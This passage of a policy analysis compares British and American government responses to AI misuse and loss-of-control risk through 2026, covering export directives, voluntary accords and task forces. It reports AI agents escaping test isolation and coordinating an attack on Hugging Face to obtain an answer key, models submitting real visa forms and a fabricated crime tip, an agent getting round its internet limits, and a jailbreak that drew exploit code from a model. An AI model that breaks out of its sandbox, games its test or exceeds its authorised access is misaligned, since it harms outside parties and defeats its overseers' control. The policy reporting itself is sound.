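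The team had also built 50 tasks that test the separate skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one test, a model does a legitimate job while secretly sending out a model's weights, and a second model tries to spot the theft. A government that worried only about criminals would have little reason to fund such tests. The institute had more than 80 automated tests of hacking skill, while its criminal misuse tests only measured whether a model would answer a single written request for help with a crime. It planned to study loss of control inside AI companies next, including whether a model could plant flaws in its developer's own code.

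The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of two years of testing, has a chapter on loss of control. In August 2026 Eastern Eye, a British weekly, reported that recent tests had found models attempting cyberattacks, creating fake identities and hiding what they had done, all without being instructed to.

The funding also grew. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the first grants under the new name, which were worth up to £200,000 each and covered "oversight and control" as well as misuse. In July 2025 the institute started the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. By 20 February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and made its first 60 awards, to projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI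 and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Single grants can be as large as £1 million, according to The Alignment Project.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports him and his ministers. In October his government promised it another £120 million, along with £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats (*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, The Straits Times).

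The institute's work on loss of control therefore grew after the renaming. It is harder to tell whether it grew as a share of all the institute's work, because the institute says its work is too sensitive to publish in full. Ministers have spent heavily on defence against attackers. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions £500 million of new money in the October Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. If the institute's £120 million is the part for testing, about three-quarters of the £500 million is for defending Britain against attacks.

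Some of the money for the alignment fund comes from companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and the AI Security Institute lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the other backers. Companies whose models the institute tests are therefore helping to pay for research it commissions. Khlaaf's concern about independence applies to some extent here, although grants to outside researchers are separate from the tests.

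### A promised law that has not arrived

Before the renaming, ministers planned to go beyond research and legislate. In a statement on the UK Parliament website that uses the institute's old name, the government promised a law that would strengthen the institute and place "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". It said the requirements would deliver a pledge from Labour's election manifesto, which it had repeated in the King's Speech of July 2024, where the government lists its planned laws.

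At the start of December 2026 Britain still had no such law. In January a minister told the House of Lords that existing regulators would deal with AI, informed by the institute's findings, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. The law firm TLT (2026) wrote in October that policymakers still preferred practical tools, such as a new risk management toolkit for public bodies, to rules specifically for AI.

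MPs have become impatient with gaps in Britain's AI safeguards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. For example, nobody can require a developer to hand over a model for testing or to report an incident, and nobody can stop an unsafe release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, this regulator could pause high-risk training as well as block deployment.

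On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The institute's directors had just written to him (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this.

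Burnham's main response was diplomatic. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under it, people could tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work. It would also keep AI "out of the hands of bad actors". The committee's list of gaps includes incident reporting and independent checks, and Parliament could require both of any company operating in Britain without waiting for a treaty. Burnham instead asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. The only bill his office named is about cyber security.

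### Cheap measures, taken and not taken

Britain has taken the steps against loss of control that a research body could carry out with companies' consent. It has not taken several others that would also give a rival no advantage, such as compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Ministers don't seem to object to reporting duties in general, since the planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services, data centres and IT providers report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. But an AI company whose model evaded its controls during training, without attacking anyone, would have no equivalent duty.

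Disbelief explains this pattern poorly, because a government that thought loss of control was fantasy would be unlikely to fund 60 projects to prevent it. Political convenience also fits badly, because it predicts that a government will take all the easy steps, and Britain did not. Industry influence fits better, because Britain's steps required nothing of companies that they had not agreed to. Existing agencies explain the pattern almost as well, because Britain has long had cyber regulators that can receive reports of attacks but has no regulator for frontier models.

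One interpretation is that the government chose the word "security" to protect work it believed in. The Center for AI Policy observed that bias was a partisan subject, and dropping it may have made the rest of the remit easier to defend. "Security" was also broad enough to cover loss of control. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, included AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" among potential future threats, according to the House of Lords Library. The growth in research fits this interpretation, but no minister has given this reason for the change, and the research might have grown just as fast under the old name as models became more capable.

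On the other reading, the new name reduced what ministers could be asked to do. In a parliamentary answer of December 2025 headed *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote that loss of control "warrants close attention" and that the institute's role was to build the evidence. Asked in March 2026 how his department defined loss of control, he again pointed to the institute's research, this time under the heading *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*. But having a research institute lets a minister answer questions about the danger without discussing rules, whatever the institute is called. The delay to the law had also begun before the renaming, and MPs kept demanding legislation afterwards.

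The government's dependence on AI companies is a more likely reason for the lack of rules than the institute's new name. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Most of these developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of much British law. Ministers might reasonably fear that a strict law would lead companies to stop sharing models early. Even a reporting rule that was cheap to follow could then deprive Britain of its best source of information. That argument weakened in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If companies can refuse access under the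 voluntary system, ministers have less to lose by making it compulsory.

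## US federal orders on advanced models, October 2023 to June 2026

The United States has power over frontier developers that Britain lacks, because most of them are American companies. President Joe Biden required developers to report on their most powerful models, including any tests of whether a model could copy itself. Donald Trump cancelled the requirement on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June 2026 his Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone.

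| Date | Document | On misuse | On loss of control | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Reports on tests for biological weapons and hacking | Reports on tests for self-replication | Compulsory reports |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | DNA screening, chip enforcement, tests for weapons and cyberattacks | Research on interpretability and control | None |
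| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of hacking ability | Nothing | Voluntary review |
| 12 June 2026 | Directive to Anthropic | No foreign access without a licence | Nothing | Compulsory licence |

### Biden's reporting duties

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), issued on 30 October 2023, introduced a category called the "dual-use foundation model". It covered large, general models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's first two examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. The third, evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", describes loss of control.

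Three days later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) published expert comments on the order, including one that described all three examples as potential national security risks. So people in Washington could treat loss of control as a security matter in 2023 without pointing to an enemy, although securitization theory suggests this is hard.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until officials settled on better criteria, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. The limit was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Data centres had to be reported separately if they could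 do 10^20 calculations a second, a speed that would reach the 10^26 limit in about twelve days.

Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, the October 2023 order required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws and "self-replication or propagation". A company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report on it. The order also told the Department of Energy to build tests for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, but not for evading human control. The reporting rules gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a training run or a release.

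Biden's measures against loss of control therefore imposed little burden on the United States and gave China no advantage. They do show that a government ahead in the AI race, which was tightening its chip controls in the same month, was willing to recognize the danger in law, though it avoided restraining AI development.

### Revocation and a new name

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 along with many others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Three days later he signed an order that portrayed Biden's policy as an obstacle to American leadership in AI. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that by revoking Biden's order, Trump discarded tools built to reveal the risks that alarmed his officials in 2026.

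The revocation covered reports on biological weapons as well as loss of control, along with an instruction to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. If political convenience had driven the decision, the government would have kept the cloud measure, since it was aimed at foreigners. A general dislike of regulation, or of anything Biden had signed, explains the decision better.

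In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its own institute four months earlier, and the new American name contained neither word. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results. The work that the White House gave CAISI a month later is better evidence than the name of which danger officials had in mind.

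### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The copy in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with a call to free companies from "bureaucratic red tape". It later sets out ways to deny foreign adversaries advanced computing power, such as using location features in chips to check that the chips have not reached the wrong country. That summer the administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China.

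CAISI was to work with developers to test how useful frontier models were for carrying out cyberattacks and making weapons. The White House reasoned that because America leads in AI, the risks in American models are a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. Testing American models was therefore also a way to anticipate foreign threats. CAISI was also to check adversaries' AI systems for "backdoors and other malicious behavior", a task that addressed the danger of models working against their users, but only in foreign systems.

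The biosecurity measures are harder to explain by rivalry. Institutions that take federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the White House wanted to enforce this rather than take the institutions' word for it. Screening burdens American laboratories and suppliers and does nothing to slow China, so the requirement seems to reflect sincere fear of biological misuse. But it is also cheap, and it would not bind privately funded buyers.

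The plan included one inexpensive measure against loss of control. The White House conceded that the inner workings of frontier models "are poorly understood" and proposed a research programme on methods of controlling AI systems and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, would lead it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The White House justified the programme by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. Fear of losing control would have led to much the same research, so the programme still has some value against that risk. But the officials who wrote the plan either cared mainly about reliable military systems or expected the defence argument to persuade more people.

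The White House encouraged developers to release open models, partly because these could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value", but it left the decision to each developer. The section on open models does not impose the burden of a test for biological knowledge before release. An administration that feared terrorists above all might have asked for one, because nobody can recall a model once it is openly released.

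The decision not to limit American open models can reasonably be defended. Chinese companies were already releasing capable open models, so limits would have hurt American companies and prevented little. Still, of all the documents here, the Action Plan best fits the explanation of political convenience. It kept the measures that held back China or had little downside, and it dropped the one that would have hurt American companies against Chinese competitors, though lobbying by American companies would have led to the same choices.

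### The voluntary review of June 2026

By the spring of 2026 officials were worried about hacking. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Just Security, saw an administration trying to keep its light-touch approach while facing the cyber risks of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, an essay on state control of AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drove the response after small banks alerted him to the threat. David Sacks, by then a critic of the planned order, won a short delay and a shorter review. Industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

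Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American military networks, uses classified tests to decide how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model early so that they can find and repair flaws in their systems.

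This arrangement resembles Toner's adaptation buffer, because defenders can use a new ability before attackers do. It is voluntary, and Trump added a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, but its 2027 budget request included no specific funding for it.

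The order covers neither biological weapons nor loss of control. Its tests cover what a model can do to computers and don't check whether the model tends to hide its behaviour or resist correction. Britain's institute was already testing for such tendencies. Including similar tests in the order would have added very little work for developers, because the government would have the model for weeks anyway, and it would have given China no advantage.

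That omission is evidence against political convenience as the explanation. Officials would have left out the tests if they doubted the danger, but also if they gave the job to an existing agency, the NSA, whose expertise is in breaking into computers and defending them. These two explanations are hard to separate here, though CAISI could have run the missing tests if asked.

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, which requires the systems that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system their staff depend on, according to Just Security. That provision concerns the risk of a supplier having too much control over its product.

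### The directive to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Bessent with his concerns (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). Officials gave Anthropic an ultimatum. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak simple and said other available models could do the same, but that officials insisted it had unlocked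 dangerous abilities.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company now needed a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that officials were reportedly also worried about unauthorized Chinese access.

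The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

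Both grounds require an export, but nobody had sent the model abroad. Users send requests and receive answers while the weights stay in Anthropic's data centres. BIS had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The letter also relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this applies, because a user never sees the technology itself.

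The government could reply that users can copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay answers that export law exempts compiled software from this rule even though a determined engineer can recover the original code from it. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

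Anthropic shut the models down for Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The card numbers and email addresses that a subscription business collects don't prove citizenship.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time. He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and noted its promise to work with the government on standards for releases, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the company had met the original concerns.

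Four days later Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also rejected harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the industry. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

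DW reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. OpenAI complied and called the arrangement a short-term step.

### The case for the directive and the case against

A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Sacks claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, and he denied any link to its earlier quarrels with the administration (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). He said the letter had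 not needed review by other departments.

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave users nothing they couldn't get from other models. In its own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If so, foreign hackers lost no capability when Fable 5 became unavailable. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but it also says that CAISI, which Kessler had named as the body that assesses such risks for the Commerce Department, examined its old and new safeguards and judged them extremely strong.

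The better answer to Anthropic is that officials had reason to worry about the next jailbreak. Fable 5 contains the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. A way around the safeguards had emerged within three days of release, and a broader one might follow. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, oppose the directive but accept that a model of this kind could give a hostile actor real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its guardrails failed. Anthropic had already argued that no safeguard in the industry is perfect, and that the government's standard would halt nearly every new release (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

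Critics outside the company objected to the ban's scope and the process behind it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the ban "baffling" when the same administration was loosening chip controls on China, and when it affected close allies who used Mythos to find flaws in their own critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". In Congress, Gregory Meeks complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Rep. Liccardo's office had earlier asked, in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), what this new use of export law meant for the rest of the industry.

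Some criticism of the directive goes too far. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models, since up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. But the directive's definition of a foreign national excludes citizens and lawful residents, so many of those engineers would have kept access. The two authors also note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model a day after the directive and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai must have begun building the model before the directive, but the episode gave it a sales argument and gave foreign customers a sound reason to want a supplier that Washington cannot switch off.

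### A line drawn by nationality

The directive restricted access to Fable 5 by citizenship and residence. If Anthropic had been able to check these, an American fraudster could have kept using the jailbreak, but a British bank could not have used the model to look for security flaws in its own software. If the model had begun to act against Anthropic's intentions while working for an American hospital, the directive would not have applied.

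Export law explains much of this. The administration had cancelled Biden's reporting duties and disclaimed compulsory licensing in its new order, so when it wanted to act within a day, it used its remaining power over exports, which reaches only foreigners. The explanation based on existing agencies accounts well for the shape of the measure, but less well for the government's willingness to stretch the law. In June it treated remote use of a model as an export, but it left Chinese companies free to rent advanced chips remotely until November.

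A simple explanation based on political convenience fits this episode poorly, because the order harmed a leading American developer and its American customers. Some of the harm was unintended, since the letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, and the episode lasted 18 days. A grudge may also have played a part, as one official told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor". But the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest officials would have worried about any company with a model this good at hacking. Their fear of misuse seems to have been real, and strong enough to halt a domestic product on fairly thin evidence.

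As a result, companies had less freedom to decline the voluntary review. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't take part. An official had already told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. So by the summer of 2026 the government had a way to make frontier developers submit their models, and it had tied that power to tests for hacking.

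The government could have asked for more with the support of at least one leading company. On 10 June, two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Lobbying can't explain why the government passed over Anthropic's proposal, although other companies may have wanted looser rules. Anthropic's promises to the government at the end of June deal with national-security capabilities, jailbreaks and misuse, and do not mention loss of control.

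## The agent breaches of summer 2026 and Washington's response

In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off two Anthropic models. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain them. A month later, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents under test at Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered outside systems without authorisation. No foreign actor was behind these breaches, so they are the best evidence available on whether a government changes its priorities when loss of control occurs outside the laboratory.

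### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack and had meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that nearly 700 of them had joined the attack.

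Leah Siskind studies hostile uses of AI at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. In *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026), she wrote that the agents broke in "to steal an answer key". METR later concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the test would score them. On both accounts the attack arose from the test, and nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

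At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The company had begun reviewing its test records that month, starting with hacking tests and then moving on to any test in which a model could have reached the internet. In the wider search, the company found nothing as serious, but it did find models interacting with real websites in unintended ways. In one case, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form couldn't use the dummy version, so it submitted the form on the real website.

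PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) describes two of these lesser incidents. Anthropic's test models sent 20 visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. On 18 July another model made up a tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted it to a tip website, where a spam filter caught it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Accounts differ on when the visa applications were sent. A State Department official said 19 of the 20 were sent in August 2025, while the New York Times, as relayed by the government technology news site MeriTalk, dated all of them between May and August 2026. If the official is right, Anthropic took more than a year to report most of them.

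None of these incidents meets the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the developers regained control without great difficulty. The Hugging Face attack does meet the broader definition used here. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, and OpenAI could not reliably have stopped them during the attack because it took a week to recognise them as the attackers. The visa forms look more like ordinary software errors, except that the software looked for a real website when the practice one failed.

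Siskind objects to describing such break-outs as things that happen to a company. People at OpenAI turned down the models' safety limits for the test, designed the sealed environment, and gave the agents a tool that could reach the internet. She is right about who is responsible, and careless testing is easier to fix than a model that resists correction. But nobody at OpenAI decided that hundreds of agents should cooperate in an attack, and ordinary carelessness was enough to let them. Although Siskind's work is mostly about foreign adversaries, she wanted stronger federal oversight of the companies.

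### Calls to slow down, and the companies' own pauses

Much of the pressure for restraint came from the companies themselves. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development. His two main reasons, according to *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026), were AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

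Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed with Amodei. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" also called for restraint.

Not every company joined in. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Amodei's forecast was also a worry rather than a calculation, and nobody can check it in advance. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing, which leaked that month, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The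 warning proves little about Anthropic's sincerity, because companies list every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The pauses are better evidence that the developers were worried, because they delayed the companies' own work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skill and stopped its riskier training tasks for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools, including training and testing. It later shelved the planned October release of a new model,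 GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

These pauses were restraint, but the companies had imposed them on themselves and could end them at any time. They make the government's response harder to interpret, because officials have less reason to order a halt that a company has already begun. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had kept its Fable 5 model available until the government's order arrived. Voluntary restraint depends on executives listening to their staff, and on 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems.

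### "A strong and smart president"

Trump answered Amodei on 14 September. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". He also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad, or potentially bad, things.

That month Trump telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Over the phone's loudspeaker, he said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He added that critics of AI were helping people who didn't want it to succeed, possibly political opponents or China. On this view, a foreign rival would want to spread the fear of losing control of American AI. On 26 September, the day after Washington announced a channel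 with China for AI incidents, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

Dislike of Anthropic may also have influenced him. In February he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon had moved to label it a supply chain risk. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, trace the dispute to two uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said current frontier models were not reliable enough for such weapons. So the company that argued hardest for restraint in September had already fallen out with the government over a related question. In a filing that autumn, it warned investors that its public statements on AI safety could expose it to investigations and to "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its staff, according to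 Rahman, in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Dislike of Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, though, because Altman and Musk had made much the same case.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in official communications and called on Congress to write it into law.

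The accord, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits". The first layer is monitoring models during both training and use, to check their abilities and their alignment, meaning whether they do what their developers intend. It covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and includes a commitment that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which directly addresses the summer's breaches. The other three layers are an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members, who check the controls.

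Companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and an audit committee. But the law requires listed companies to hire auditors, and regulators can punish those who mislead them. Trump called the AI accord "morally binding", but it places no legal duty on anyone. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different strictness, although the signatories promised to meet regularly and agree on standards.

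The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats the accord as a step away from regulation, contrasting it with the voluntary government review that Trump had ordered in June. The accord does give the government a smaller role, since companies choose their own examiners. But it goes further in substance than the June order, which had left out loss of control. The accord, which Trump signed three months and several breaches later, asks companies to monitor their models for it.

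Signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks said that, thanks to the president, companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is compatible with both views, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reported that Trump had by then ruled out federal regulation of AI.

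### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump wrote that its purpose was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests. He gave no deadline and did not say what powers it would have. Three officials serve under Clayton: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

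An intelligence chief mostly watches foreign governments, so Clayton's appointment could suggest that Trump saw AI chiefly as a foreign rivalry issue. But Clayton is also a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He told the Wall Street Journal that financial regulators had worked out models of risk with the industry, and he seemed to want something similar for AI.

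The force's first case came from inside the United States. Anthropic told officials about the visa applications on 8 October, and the next day the force announced that companies must disclose such incidents at once, repair any harm and prevent repeats, a process it called "not optional". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". PJ Media points out that they named no penalty for companies that fail to report.

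The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to make recommendations. It asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity, including critical infrastructure; biosecurity, including "dual-use" technology that can serve peaceful or harmful ends; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). This makes loss of control an official subject of study, alongside the two dangers that the administration already took seriously. Sacks, who had treated the accord as the solution, leads the council.

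Michael is to build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to the Hindustan Times, the charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to report such incidents. The force's final report must cover the consequences of too much regulation as well as the risks of AI. Participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg.

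### Foreign rivals and faulty products

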